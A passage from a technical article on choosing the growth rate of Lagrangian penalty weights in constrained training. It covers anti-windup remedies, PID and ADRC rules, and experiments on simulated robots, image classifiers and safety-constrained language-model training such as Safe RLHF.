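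Without a cap, changing the growth rate makes surprisingly little difference to how long the penalty takes to come down. At a rate of 0.1, λ reaches 10 and takes 180 updates to fall. At 0.5, it reaches 50 and takes 196. The growth rate scales the descent as much as the climb, so the recovery time depends mainly on the total amount of violation, here 50 × 2 = 100. Over-enforcement of 0.5 per update has to offset nearly all of that total, which takes close to 200 updates. A rate of 0.01 would avoid windup, because λ would only just reach 1 by the fiftieth update, but a penalty that slow would also have taken a long time to work on a system that could have complied from the start.

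With a cap of 2, by contrast, faster growth shortens the recovery. λ falls from 2 to 1 in 40 updates at a rate of 0.05, 20 at 0.1 and 4 at 0.5. A well-chosen cap therefore removes one of the main objections to fast growth.

Stricter limits make windup last longer when harm scores cannot go below zero, because a lower limit reduces how far λ can fall at each update. Fifty updates at an average harm of 0.50, with a limit of 0.10, add up to 20 units of violation. Even a model that gave no harmful answers would need up to 200 updates to offset them. With a limit of 0.01, it would need up to 2,450.

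λ climbs higher under multiplicative growth but falls faster. If each update adds 0.05 times the violation to the logarithm of λ, a penalty that starts at 0.1 reaches about 15 after the same 50 updates, three times the additive peak. It then takes about 108 updates to return to 1. The system spends fewer updates under an excessive penalty, but the excess is much larger at first.

A proportional term shortens the recovery without clearing the running total. With β = 3, the term immediately subtracts 1.5 from the penalty of a system that is 0.5 below its limit, and λ returns to 1 after 100 updates instead of 160.

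### Caps and pauses

Remedies for windup affect only what happens after the system complies, not how soon it complies. The University of Illinois engineering lecture *Integrator Anti-windup* explains that in machines, correcting for saturation prevents overshoot and oscillation, but the response remains slow because of the equipment's physical limits.

The table compares several of them on the same example, with a cost of 3 and a limit of 1. In this example, the system becomes able to comply after 50 updates and then stays 0.5 below the limit until λ returns to 1.

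| Remedy | Setting | Highest λ | Updates until λ is no longer above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 160 |
| Cap | λ cannot exceed 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Back-calculation | a tenth of any excess over 2 drains away per update | 2 | 55 |
| Leak | λ loses 5% of its value per update | 1.85 | 9 |
| Dual restart | λ drops to zero on compliance | 5 | 1 |
| Gradual limit | the limit tightens from 3 to 1 over about 50 updates | 3 | about 80 |

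The simplest remedy is to cap the penalty weight, which developers already do widely. But to set the cap well, they need to know roughly how large a penalty the rule requires, which is what the update was supposed to determine. If the cap is below the required penalty, the violation becomes permanent. In the previous section's oscillator model, a λ of 1 held the cost at its limit. With λ capped at 0.8, the cost would settle 0.2 above the limit.

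A cap that is high enough at first can become too low. If the unpenalised cost in that model drifts upward by 0.1 per unit of time, the required λ passes a cap of 2 after ten units, and the violation then grows for as long as the drift continues. Scaling up the rewards without scaling up the cap has a similar effect. If λ stays at its cap while the system is still breaking the rule, either the cap is too low or the system cannot comply. Temporarily raising the cap should help to tell which.

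Developers can also pause the accumulation while λ is at its cap. Under the basic update, λ is the running total, so pausing has the same effect as capping. The two differ once the penalty has a proportional term. With a cap of 5, a violation of 2 and β = 1, the proportional term adds 2, so λ reaches the cap when the running total is 3. Pausing holds the total at 3, whereas capping only the total lets it rise to 5. When the system gets to 0.5 below its limit, λ drops to 2.5 with the pause and to 4.5 with only the total capped.

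Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, tested a pause on a penalty weight, λ, while training simulated robots. Their program keeps λ between 0 and 50. If an update would take λ outside that range and the current violation is pushing it further out, the program leaves the running total unchanged. They then turned the pause off in three tasks, with five training runs each, and measured the cost in the worst of 20 test episodes. The average rose in all three tasks, and the largest rise was in Button1, from 0.414 to 0.668. The runs varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

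Windup at the cap would not easily explain the higher costs, because it should cause over-enforcement, which lowers costs. A better explanation would be that the running total sank too far while λ was at zero, which would make the penalty respond late to new violations. Hou and colleagues report that in another task λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so the floor may well matter more than the cap here. Their rule is also unusually prone to windup because it adds the running total to the previous λ at every update, instead of setting λ from the total, so past violations accumulate twice. The benefit of pausing could be smaller under an ordinary PID rule.

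Not every version of pausing suits a penalty. In one version that Caparroz and colleagues list, the controller stops accumulating whenever the error exceeds a threshold. If λ were updated this way, the penalty would stop growing just when the violations were worst, and a system could avoid further growth by breaking the rule badly enough.

### Back-calculation

Back-calculation lets the running total go past the limit and then pulls it back. At each update, the controller subtracts from the total a fraction of the difference between the output it calculated and the output the equipment could deliver. In the example, with a limit of 2 on λ and a fraction of one tenth, each update adds 0.1 to the total and subtracts a tenth of the excess over 2. These amounts are equal when the total reaches 3, so it stops rising there.

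Recovery takes longer than with a plain cap, but this method lets engineers choose how fast the total drains. In a controller with a proportional term, a cap on the whole output with an instant correction takes the system out of saturation quickly, but often makes it approach the target more slowly. Åström and Murray also mention that if the total drains too fast, measurement noise can reset it when it shouldn't. A single noisy reading can push the calculated λ over its limit for one update, and a strong correction will then remove part of a total that was correct.

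The best drain rate depends on why the controller saturated. Caparroz and colleagues compared methods in simulations of simple processes with a time delay. The usual rule of thumb for the drain rate was usually the best choice when the target was out of reach. In those cases, the wrong method could produce up to 15 times as much error as the best one. When a temporary disturbance caused the saturation, the same rule of thumb was often among the worst choices. Developers often won't know whether a rule is one an AI system can never satisfy, which resembles the unreachable target, or one it can't satisfy yet, which is more like the temporary disturbance.

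The case for using back-calculation with a cap on λ during training rests on this analogy with industrial controllers. The closest mathematical work deals with λ's floor at zero. Centorrino and colleagues keep an internal total that decays back to zero whenever λ is at its floor. They prove convergence for several kinds of well-behaved problem and give numerical examples, including one with a controller that plans ahead. Casti and colleagues apply a similar correction to problems whose objectives and limits change over time, and they also report numerical tests. Neither group trained a neural network with its method.

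### Leaks and resets

A leaky total loses a fixed percentage of its value at every update, so old violations gradually stop counting. It needs no cap or test for saturation. With a 5% leak and a steady violation of 2, λ approaches 2, where the leak removes as much as the violation adds.

The price is a lasting violation. To hold λ at 1 against a 5% leak, the system has to put back 0.05 at every update, and at a growth rate of 0.05 that takes a permanent violation of 1. In general,

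lasting violation = leak × required λ ÷ growth rate

A leak of 0.1% would reduce the lasting violation to 0.02, but λ would climb to 4.9 and take about 140 updates to come down, which is hardly better than with no leak. Faster growth also reduces the lasting violation, but it raises the level that λ can reach while the system cannot comply.

In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots using a weighted average of past violations instead of a running total. They had noticed that the total grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the untrained robot is unsafe. The average was one of several new components in their method. Their published pseudocode differs from their equations in a way that would prevent the average from ever falling, so it isn't clear which version they tested.

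Theorists also use leaks because they can make convergence easier to prove. They add a penalty on the square of λ to the training problem, which has the same effect as a leak. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such methods, RPG-PD and C-PG, which guarantee that the final version of the system converges, not just the average over training.

A more drastic method, the *dual restart*, sets λ to zero as soon as the measured cost is below the limit. Gallego-Posada and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to prevent over-enforcement, and researchers have tested it on penalty weights in training. The reasoning comes from game theory. If the system is strictly inside its limit, the best value of λ at that moment is zero.

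But the best behaviour usually lies exactly at the limit, where λ has to stay positive to hold it there. Sohrabi and colleagues point out that noise, rounding errors or a brief dip can make a system at the limit look strictly inside it. If the true cost is at the limit and the measurement errors are symmetric, half of all measurements will be below it, so the chance of getting through ten updates without a false reset is about one in a thousand. If the violation without a penalty is 1 and the growth rate is 0.05, λ needs at least 20 updates after each reset to get back to 1, and the system breaks the rule in the meantime.

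Developers could require a margin before resetting λ. If the measured cost must be at least two standard deviations of the noise below the limit, false resets happen about once in 44 updates, and at three standard deviations about once in 740. But a system that over-enforces by less than the margin will then rarely trigger a reset, so some of the fault that resets were meant to fix will remain.

### A limit that tightens gradually

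All the remedies so far act on λ after violations have started to pile up. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* describes a way to make the pile smaller. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control, a technique from control engineering. The method compares the cost with a temporary limit that starts at the system's current cost and moves smoothly to the real one. If the cost starts at x₀, is not yet changing, and has a final limit of d, the temporary limit at time t is

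d + (x₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed of tightening. In the example, with a starting cost of 3, a final limit of 1 and c = 0.1, the temporary limit is about 2.5 after 10 updates, 1.8 after 20 and 1.1 after 50. A system that follows it exactly builds up no violation in its running total.

That system has still broken the real rule throughout. The schedule permits a total violation of 2(x₀ − d)/c, which is 40 units here, and a slower schedule permits more. The method allows this on purpose, to leave room for exploration early in training. This is harmless in a simulator but hard to justify for a system that learns while people are using it. If the system cannot follow the temporary limit, λ winds up anyway. In the table it reaches 3 instead of 5, because the cost stays at 3 while the limit moves away from it.

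The other half of the ADRC method is a disturbance estimate. The method treats the acceleration of the cost as the sum of λ's effect and a single unknown disturbance, which covers everything else, including noise, modelling errors and the changing pull of the reward. A small program called an observer compares how the cost is moving with how it should move under the current λ, and attributes the difference to the disturbance. The estimate closes about 63% of any gap between it and the true disturbance in a time of 1/ω, where ω is the observer's gain. The method then adjusts λ to cancel the estimated disturbance. A higher gain lets it cancel disturbances sooner but also makes it respond more strongly to noise. Researchers have tested the whole method on penalty weights in simulated robot tasks.

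However, the disturbance estimate does not protect against windup, because the full ADRC rule still contains a running total of the gaps between the cost and the temporary limit. Saturation can also make the observer's estimate wrong. If λ has stopped affecting the cost, the observer's calculation still includes λ's full expected effect. It counts the missing effect as a larger disturbance, which raises λ further. Åström and Murray describe the standard correction for machines, which is to give the observer the input that the equipment delivered instead of the one the controller calculated. For λ, this would require a formula for the actual effect of a given penalty. Developers who rescale the objective could try λ/(1+λ) as a starting point, but they have no such formula for a system that has not yet learned how to obey the rule.

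## Experiments with simulated robots and small neural networks

Most later experiments on the growth rate of λ build on those that Stooke and colleagues ran in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. A robot earns reward by reaching goals or pressing buttons, and it incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The robots range from a simple point that drives and turns to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Hazards often lie on the direct route, so a robot trained only for reward breaks every cost limit by a wide margin.

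### Growth rates in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tried growth rates from about 0.0001 to 0.1 on four tasks, with four training runs at each setting. They updated λ after every round of about 13,000 simulated steps. On a task where the four-legged robot walks to goals, faster growth made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared. But the fastest rates lowered the return, the total reward the robot earns in an episode.

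To find out why, they compared growth rates of 0.001 and 0.1 on a button-pressing task. They tracked λ/(1+λ), the share of the training objective that goes to reducing cost. At 0.1, the share kept jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Near 1, an update teaches the robot almost nothing about pressing buttons, and near 0, the robot learns to press them with little regard for hazards. The cost stayed near the limit, but the robot earned less reward in the long run.

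Adding a proportional term to the slower rule worked better. λ held fairly steady despite noisy measurements, so the robot could improve at its task in every round. On the walking task, a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 reduced most swings to the level of the noise at any growth rate above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to a growth rate of about 0.1. Total violation over training also fell on all four tasks for growth rates below 0.1. Above 0.1, the accumulated part of the penalty dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Four runs are too few to rank neighbouring settings, but the same pattern appeared with three different robots.

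A derivative term removed the remaining cost overshoot on the button task, with or without a proportional term. In two other tasks, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit, which could give people monitoring a system more time to step in.

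### Why the swings shrank when the model predicts less damping

The oscillator model predicts weaker damping when the penalty grows faster. But if the cost is already rising as it crosses the limit, the model also predicts that faster growth makes the swings in cost smaller, with the first swing roughly proportional to 1/√α, where α is the growth rate. The swing in λ doesn't shrink in the same way.

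For the learner from the earlier example that starts inside its limit, λ climbs to 1.44 at α = 4 and then dips to 0.80 before settling at 1. At α = 100, the cost overshoot is only a quarter as large, but λ climbs to 1.85 and dips to 0.27. These larger swings in λ make the weaker damping obvious, but somebody looking only at the cost would conclude that faster growth had calmed the system.

Noise probably adds to the swings in λ. At a growth rate of 0.1, an error of 10 in the measured cost moves λ by 1, which is enough to take the cost's share of the objective from 0% to 50%. At a rate of 0.001, the same error moves λ by 0.01. The cost reacts more slowly than λ because the learning algorithm, PPO, limits how much one update can change the robot's behaviour. A fast penalty can therefore switch on and off while the cost barely changes. Stooke and colleagues also smoothed the cost curves in the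 comparison of 0.001 and 0.1, which may hide some of the movement.

The model's prediction does hold in a simpler experiment. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate two species of iris, with a separate rule, and so a separate penalty weight λ, for each of the 70 flowers in the training set. The problem is convex and the measurements contain no noise. With plain accumulation or momentum, larger steps for λ increased the oscillations, and no step size they tried brought the penalty weights to their correct values. The νPI rule reached those values once its proportional gain was at least 1, and higher gains widened the range of growth rates that worked.

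### Limiting the size of an image classifier

Noise can't be the only reason that fast penalty growth hurts performance, because the same drop appears when the program can calculate exactly how far it is over the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, under a limit on the share of its parameters that may be active, which the program can calculate exactly. Almost all the parameters are active at the start, so training begins far above the limit. The network generally classifies better with more active parameters.

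One test updated λ with Adam, whose step size is roughly how far λ moves per update, and varied that step size by a factor of 8,000. The table gives five of the eight settings for a limit of 50%.

| Step size for λ | Final share active | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 52.0% | 98.5% | 88.2% |
| 0.0001 | 43.3% | 97.8% | 88.3% |
| 0.001 | 49.9% | 97.2% | 87.5% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 85.9% |
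| 0.08 | 50.0% | 90.5% | 77.0% |

The slowest-growing penalty left the network slightly over the limit. With a limit of 30%, it left almost 52% of the parameters active. A penalty that grew ten times faster reduced the share to well below 50%. The three fastest-growing penalties in the table all brought the network almost exactly to the limit, but accuracy fell as the step size rose.

The network's smaller size cannot explain that fall. At a step size of 0.08, the network had more active parameters than at 0.0001, yet its test accuracy was 11 percentage points lower. The damage must have come from the path training took. A plausible explanation is that a fast penalty switches off useful parts of the network early on, and the network doesn't fully recover when the penalty eases. Sohrabi and colleagues give no measure of spread for these runs, so small differences between rows may be due to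 chance.

Final compliance is therefore a poor guide to choosing the growth rate. Developers who checked only whether the network met its limit would see no difference between step sizes of 0.01 and 0.08. Tuning by trial and error would also be hard, because the final violation doesn't rise or fall steadily as the step size increases.

### Proportional terms and resets on the same classifier

Sohrabi and colleagues also compared plain accumulation, dual restarts and νPI on this classifier, using a growth rate of 0.0008 and five runs for each. These are the averages for a limit of 30%.

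| Rule for λ | Final share active | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accumulation | 16.1% | 95.9% | 86.4% |
| Dual restarts | 31.3% | 97.0% | 87.6% |
| νPI, proportional gain 14.4 | 29.8% | 97.4% | 87.4% |

Plain accumulation severely over-enforced the rule, leaving the network with about half the active parameters it was allowed, but this lowered test accuracy by only about one percentage point. Dual restarts avoided over-enforcement but ended slightly over the limit, as they did at limits of 10%, 50% and 70%. νPI came within 0.2 points of the limit in all four cases.

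The comparison favours νPI somewhat, because its proportional gain differed between limits, from 1.6 at a limit of 10% to 14.4 at 30%. The gain is fairly easy to choose, though. With a limit of 30%, the final share rose steadily from 16.1% without a proportional term to 26.0% at a gain of 8 and 30.8% at a gain of 16, so developers can raise the gain if the network ends up too small and lower it if it ends up too large. At a gain of 24 the final share was 35.7%, so the network was still breaking the rule when training ended. The oscillator model predicts this too, since very strong damping slows the last part of the approach.

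When each of eight layers had its own limit and its own λ, plain accumulation did more harm. With limits of 30%, the layers ended 17 to 25 points below their limits, and test accuracy fell to 72.7%. νPI kept every layer within about 0.3 points of its limit using a single gain, and reached 82.0% accuracy. Dual restarts reached 82.9%.

νPI did badly at the strictest setting, a limit of 10% per layer. Its test accuracy averaged 42.8%, compared with 73.1% for dual restarts and 49.6% for plain accumulation. The νPI results varied a lot between runs, but its training accuracy was also slightly below that of dual restarts. Keeping the cost close to the limit doesn't guarantee the best network.

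Noise changes how much a proportional term helps. Sohrabi and colleagues found the unsmoothed term unstable when they trained a classifier on census data to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten groups defined by race and gender. With heavy smoothing (ν = 0.99), νPI reduced the largest violation faster than plain accumulation and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89%, but both rules ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%.

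### Fixed penalties compared with growing ones

If developers knew the right λ in advance, they could set it at the start and would not need to grow it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple point robot on four navigation tasks: circling, reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. For each task, they trained robots with 25 fixed values of λ, with ten runs per value, and picked the value at which the final cost met the limit of 25.

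That value differed between tasks, and a task's difficulty did not predict it. It rose from the circling task to the goal task to the button task, then fell for the pushing task, which Spoor and colleagues consider the hardest. Returns dropped above the right value. Finding it took 250 training runs per task, which would be impractical for a large system.

A penalty that grew by plain accumulation did as well as the best fixed penalty on the circling and goal tasks, and the robot earned more reward with it on the button and pushing tasks. The difference seems to come from early in training, when the growing penalty was still small. The robot first learned to earn reward, breaking the rule as it did so, and then moved back towards the limit. Under the fixed penalty, it was more cautious throughout and improved more slowly.

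This is a reason to let violations continue for a while in a simulator, where they do no harm. The pushing task is weaker evidence than the other tasks because the robots were still improving when training stopped.

The image classifier results give some support for fixed penalties once the right λ is known. Sohrabi and colleagues took the final λ from νPI runs with a limit of 30% and used it as a fixed penalty in new runs. The share of active parameters ended close to the limit. The final λ from plain accumulation did not work as a fixed penalty because over-enforcement had driven it to zero, and a fixed λ of zero left the network fully active.

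### A comparison between two very different growth rates

Spoor and colleagues then compared plain accumulation with a proportional-integral (PI) rule on the same four tasks, using six runs each. They measured the share of time steps with a violation and the best return, both after the cost first fell to the limit.

| Task | Violations, plain | Violations, PI | Best return, plain | Best return, PI |
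|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goals | 47.3% | never reached the limit | 18.76 | – |
| Buttons | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Pushing | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that the PI rule makes λ steadier but does not reliably improve compliance, and that developers need to tune it. They are right about the tuning, but the experiment shows little about the effect of the proportional term, because the two rules also had very different growth rates.

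The growth rate was 0.035 for plain accumulation and 0.0001 for the PI rule, a 350-fold difference. How much this matters depends on the optimiser for λ, which Spoor and colleagues do not name. Their equation shows a step proportional to the violation, so a violation of 25 would raise λ by 0.875 per update under plain accumulation and by 0.0025 under the PI rule. However, the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark uses the 0.035 rate with Adam. If Spoor and colleagues did too, plain accumulation would raise λ by about 0.035 per update, which is about 14 times the increase under the PI rule at a violation of 25 and about 70 times at a violation of 5.

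Plain accumulation was therefore much faster with either optimiser. The PI rule's proportional gain was also only 0.0001, so a violation of 25 added 0.0025 to the penalty, the same as a single update of the running total. In the Safety Gym experiments, the proportional gain was 2.5 to 10,000 times the growth rate, depending on the setting. Here the proportional gain and the growth rate were equal, so the PI rule was in effect a slow version of plain accumulation.

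The results make more sense as a comparison of growth rates. The slow penalty swung less and had far fewer violations on two tasks, did about equally well on a third, and never brought the cost down to the limit on the fourth. At a steady violation of 25 and one update per 20,000 steps, λ would need 8 million steps to reach 1, so it may have grown too slowly for the goal task.

The measure also favours slow penalties because it starts counting only when the cost first reaches the limit. A system that breaks the rule for most of training and then settles with little fluctuation can score better than one that complies early but swings around the limit. Stooke and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up violations from the first update.

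The scale of the rewards may also have affected the results. Stooke and colleagues propose a correction to make growth rates less dependent on this scale. It rescales the cost part of each update so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. When they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on one task, the learning curves with the correction were almost identical. Spoor and colleagues did not use a correction like this, so some of the variation they found in the best λ may come from differences in reward scale between tasks.

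### Checking the reductions reported for ADRC

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* presents a method that combines a gradually tightening limit with an estimate of disturbances. The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost, compared with earlier penalty rules. The experiments cover 12 tasks with three simulated robots.

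All three reductions match a single comparison. On a task in which a simulated race car drives to goals, trained with PPO, the car broke the limit in 79.25% of training episodes with a PID penalty and 20.43% with ADRC. The ADRC figure is the best of three settings for one of its gains, while the PID penalty was run only with the OmniSafe library's default setting, which the ADRC experiments used for every task without tuning. In the main results for the same task, averaged over five runs, the rate was 72.3% with PID and 47.1% with ADRC, a reduction of about 35%. Each method's results varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, so even this difference could be partly chance.

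It is also unclear which experiment produced the 20.43%. An appendix table lists identical ADRC results under a different task and learning algorithm. PID's violation rate there was 38.40%, which would make the reduction about 47%. Several other rows also appear under two tasks, and in some of them the labels for plain accumulation and PID are swapped. These look like copying errors, but readers can't tell which version is correct.

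With PPO, ADRC had a lower average violation rate than PID on all eight tasks with wheeled robots, by 16 to 35 percentage points. That consistency is more convincing than the largest single figure. On the four tasks with a legged robot, violations were rare under almost every penalty rule with PPO, so those tasks provide little evidence about how fast a penalty should grow.

The reason ADRC did better is less clear. Its gains adjust during training, while the PID gains stay at their defaults, so some of the benefit could come from a better growth rate for each task. In the ADRC experiments on the race-car task, removing either the tightening limit or the adjustable gain raised the violation rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%, still below PID's 79%. Both parts therefore seem to help. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which removal produced which number, so the results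 don't show which part matters more.

ADRC still needs tuning. On a task in which a car pushes a box, ADRC with PPO had a violation rate of 42.8% when one of its gains was set to 0.01, 16.3% at 0.1 and 86.1% at 1. The last rate was worse than those of PID (67.3%) and plain accumulation (46.4%). This gain multiplies the accumulated part of the penalty, so the results fit the idea that a penalty can grow too slowly or too fast, although the gain also affects other parts of the rule.

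Some of the improvement looks like over-enforcement. With one learning algorithm, ADRC cut violations during training from 39.3% of episodes to 0.9% in a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit. But the average cost was 12, less than half the limit of 25, and the average reward was about 25% lower than with PID. Developers who care mainly about avoiding violations might accept the lower reward. They could also get some of the same effect by giving an ordinary penalty a stricter limit, and it would be useful to compare ADRC with that approach.

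Fewer violations during training did not always produce a better final robot. On a running task, an older Lagrangian method called PDO broke the limit in 32% of training episodes, compared with 1.2% for the highest-reward version of ADRC. But PDO had a slightly higher reward and a lower cost in tests after training. The order reversed on the hopping task. With only three runs each, neither result is firm, but they support Spoor and colleagues' suggestion that developers should decide whether they care about violations during training or only about the system they release.

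### When the system's estimate of cost is wrong

The experiments discussed so far mostly use on-policy training, in which the system learns from episodes it has just completed. Off-policy training reuses a store of older experience. This saves simulation time, but the system has to rely more heavily on a neural network's estimate of how much rule-breaking each action will lead to. The penalty is λ times that estimate, so if the network gives a safe action and a dangerous one the same estimate, a larger λ won't make the system prefer the safe one.

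The ADRC experiments contain a possible example. They used two off-policy algorithms, DDPG and TD3, each with three penalty rules, on a task where a simulated car presses buttons. In all six combinations, the car broke the limit in about 99% of episodes or more, with average costs between 76 and 89 against a limit of 25. With TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, the choice of rule made a clear difference on the same task. The violation rate was 74% with plain accumulation, 69% with PID and 53% with ADRC.

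Poor cost estimates would explain why the rule hardly mattered in off-policy training, but so would slow learning. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare the estimated costs with the costs the robots went on to incur. This matters for choosing a growth rate because faster growth helps only if the penalty pushes the robots toward lower costs. When the estimate is wrong, λ can keep building up until the estimate improves.

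### Learners that cannot see the penalty coming

In the Safety Gym sweep and the Adam test on the image classifier, the researchers varied the growth rate and kept the rest of the training setup fixed, so any differences in the results are due to the growth rate or chance. Field studies of people can rarely isolate the effect of a penalty's steepness this way, because governments seldom set the steepness at random.

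The drawback of these experiments is that the learners are very simple. The Safety Gym robots sense nearby objects and their own joints but not λ, so they can't anticipate an increase and hold back, or behave well for a few rounds to lower the penalty.

Most of the robot tasks involve moving around a flat arena and avoiding obstacles. The simulator registers every contact with a hazard, so the robots can't hide a violation. Penalty growth rates that work here could be too fast for a system whose overseers measure violations less reliably, because faster growth also amplifies their measurement errors.

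## Experiments in training language models

No program can detect harmful answers from a language model as reliably as a simulator can detect a robot touching a hazard, so developers train a second neural network to estimate how harmful each answer is. Dai and colleagues did this in Safe RLHF, and most later work that trains language models under a limit on estimated harm builds on their method. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

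### A cost learned from human judgements

For Safe RLHF, crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it as safe or unsafe. They then rank answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. One network, the reward model, learns to predict the helpfulness ranking, and another, the cost model, learns to predict the harmlessness ranking.

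Rankings alone can't support a cost limit, because adding 5 to every score would leave all the rankings unchanged. The cost model therefore also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which should make harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below.

The cost model makes mistakes. In tests, the versions from three rounds of training ranked two answers correctly 74% to 76% of the time, and correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or unsafe. A higher λ magnifies these mistakes. If the cost model scores a harmless answer 1 point too high, the answer loses 1 point at λ = 1 and 10 points at λ = 10.

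### How fast λ grows in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues update λ with

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × violation

Here α is the growth rate, and the violation is a moving average of the cost model's scores minus the cost limit. Because each step changes ln λ, λ always stays above zero. The extra λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the slope of λ × violation with respect to ln λ is λ × violation.

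Under a constant violation v, the continuous version of this rule is λ' = αvλ². Its solution, for a starting value λ₀, is

λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 − αvλ₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(αvλ₀), where λ becomes infinite. A real program updates λ in separate steps, so λ stays finite, but it still grows explosively around that time. The table compares three rules for λ₀ = 1 and αv = 0.01.

| Rule | λ after 50 updates | After 90 | After 100 | Updates to reach 2.5 | Updates to reach 7.5 |
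|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 150 | 650 |
| Log step without the extra λ | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 92 | 202 |
| Safe RLHF | 2.0 | 9.0 | 52 | 61 | 88 |

Under the Safe RLHF rule, λ passes 1,000 at update 103 and 100 billion at update 104. Each tenfold rise takes roughly a tenth as long as the one before. Going from 0.1 to 1 takes about 900 updates, from 1 to 10 about 90, and from 10 to 100 about 10.

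The last two columns show why this matters for a language model. In the invented example, only a λ between 2.5 and 7.5 removes the harmful answer and keeps the useful medical one. λ stays in that range for 500 updates under the additive rule and 27 under the Safe RLHF rule. Normally the violation shrinks as the model learns, so λ can settle long before it becomes very large. But if the model is slow to respond, the Safe RLHF rule leaves much less time before the penalty starts to remove useful answers.

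### What the adaptive penalty contributed

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Not all of the drop can be attributed to the adaptive λ, because Dai and colleagues also changed a lot else between rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Growth rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
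| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Updates until λ explodes, at a constant violation of 1 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| New prompts from red-teaming | no | yes | yes |

Each round also used new answers, new human judgements, and newly trained reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked to the training data. They reserved a tenth of the red-team prompts for the test, so models trained on similar attacks had an advantage. The effect of the faster growth rate can't be separated from those of the stricter limit and the new data.

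A comparison with fixed weights gives better evidence about λ itself. Dai and colleagues trained models with the weight on cost fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the starting model. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the answers less than the adaptive λ did.

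Even this comparison may have changed more than λ. Training normally includes a separate penalty, the KL penalty, for drifting too far from the starting model. Safe RLHF divides its objective by 1 + λ and splits the KL penalty between reward and cost, so that penalty stays equally strong as λ grows. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary KL penalty, a weight of 100 would have made it about 100 times weaker relative to the cost. Some of the damage from heavy fixed weights could therefore come from models drifting too far. Dai and colleagues also suggest that the fixed-weight method lacks the cost model's safety classification, which would be another difference.

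They plot λ alongside the average cost for the first round and report that λ falls once the model is within the limit, which they credit with preventing over-enforcement. The plot covers a single run at one growth rate, so it can't show whether slower or faster growth would have worked better.

### A deliberately fast penalty

Li and colleagues tested what happens when λ grows too fast. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Dai and colleagues and used the first-round reward and cost models, but raised λ's growth rate from 0.01 to 0.5. They also made the language model learn about five times faster. They chose these settings to make ordinary updates unstable.

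Their remedy replaces the current violation in the update of ln λ with

2 × current violation − previous violation

This is the νPI rule with no smoothing and equal gains, applied to ln λ. Training with this rule ended within the limit and with competitive rewards, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety scores. Li and colleagues show the results only as plots and test only one growth rate on the language model, so they don't establish where instability begins.

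The same paper gives a two-answer example in which that point can be calculated. One answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the rule allows the first at most 30% of the time. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, and the step sizes for the model and λ are both 0.6. Ordinary updates keep oscillating, while the predictive version converges.

A linear approximation near the solution explains why. If the model and λ update at the same time, each update enlarges small swings by about 2%, and a full swing takes about 23 updates. The swings die out only if the step size for λ is below about 0.24, which is the weight of the KL penalty (0.05) divided by the variance of the cost when the model is at the limit (0.21). A weaker KL penalty would let the model move further from its starting point, but it would also damp the swings less, so λ would have to grow more slowly to avoid oscillation.

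Stability also depends on when the program measures the violation. If it did so after updating the model, the same step size of 0.6 would make the swings shrink by about 1.5% per update. In this example, a delay of one update is enough to make a stable penalty unstable.

### A run with only twenty updates

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adapts DPO to a cost limit. The method first trains one model on the helpfulness pairs, then uses that model's information about reward to train a second on the harmlessness pairs. The version with a fixed λ saves memory because it needs two networks instead of the three in Safe RLHF.

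Their theoretical algorithm updates λ additively:

λ_new = λ + λ₁ / (C√K) × average cost

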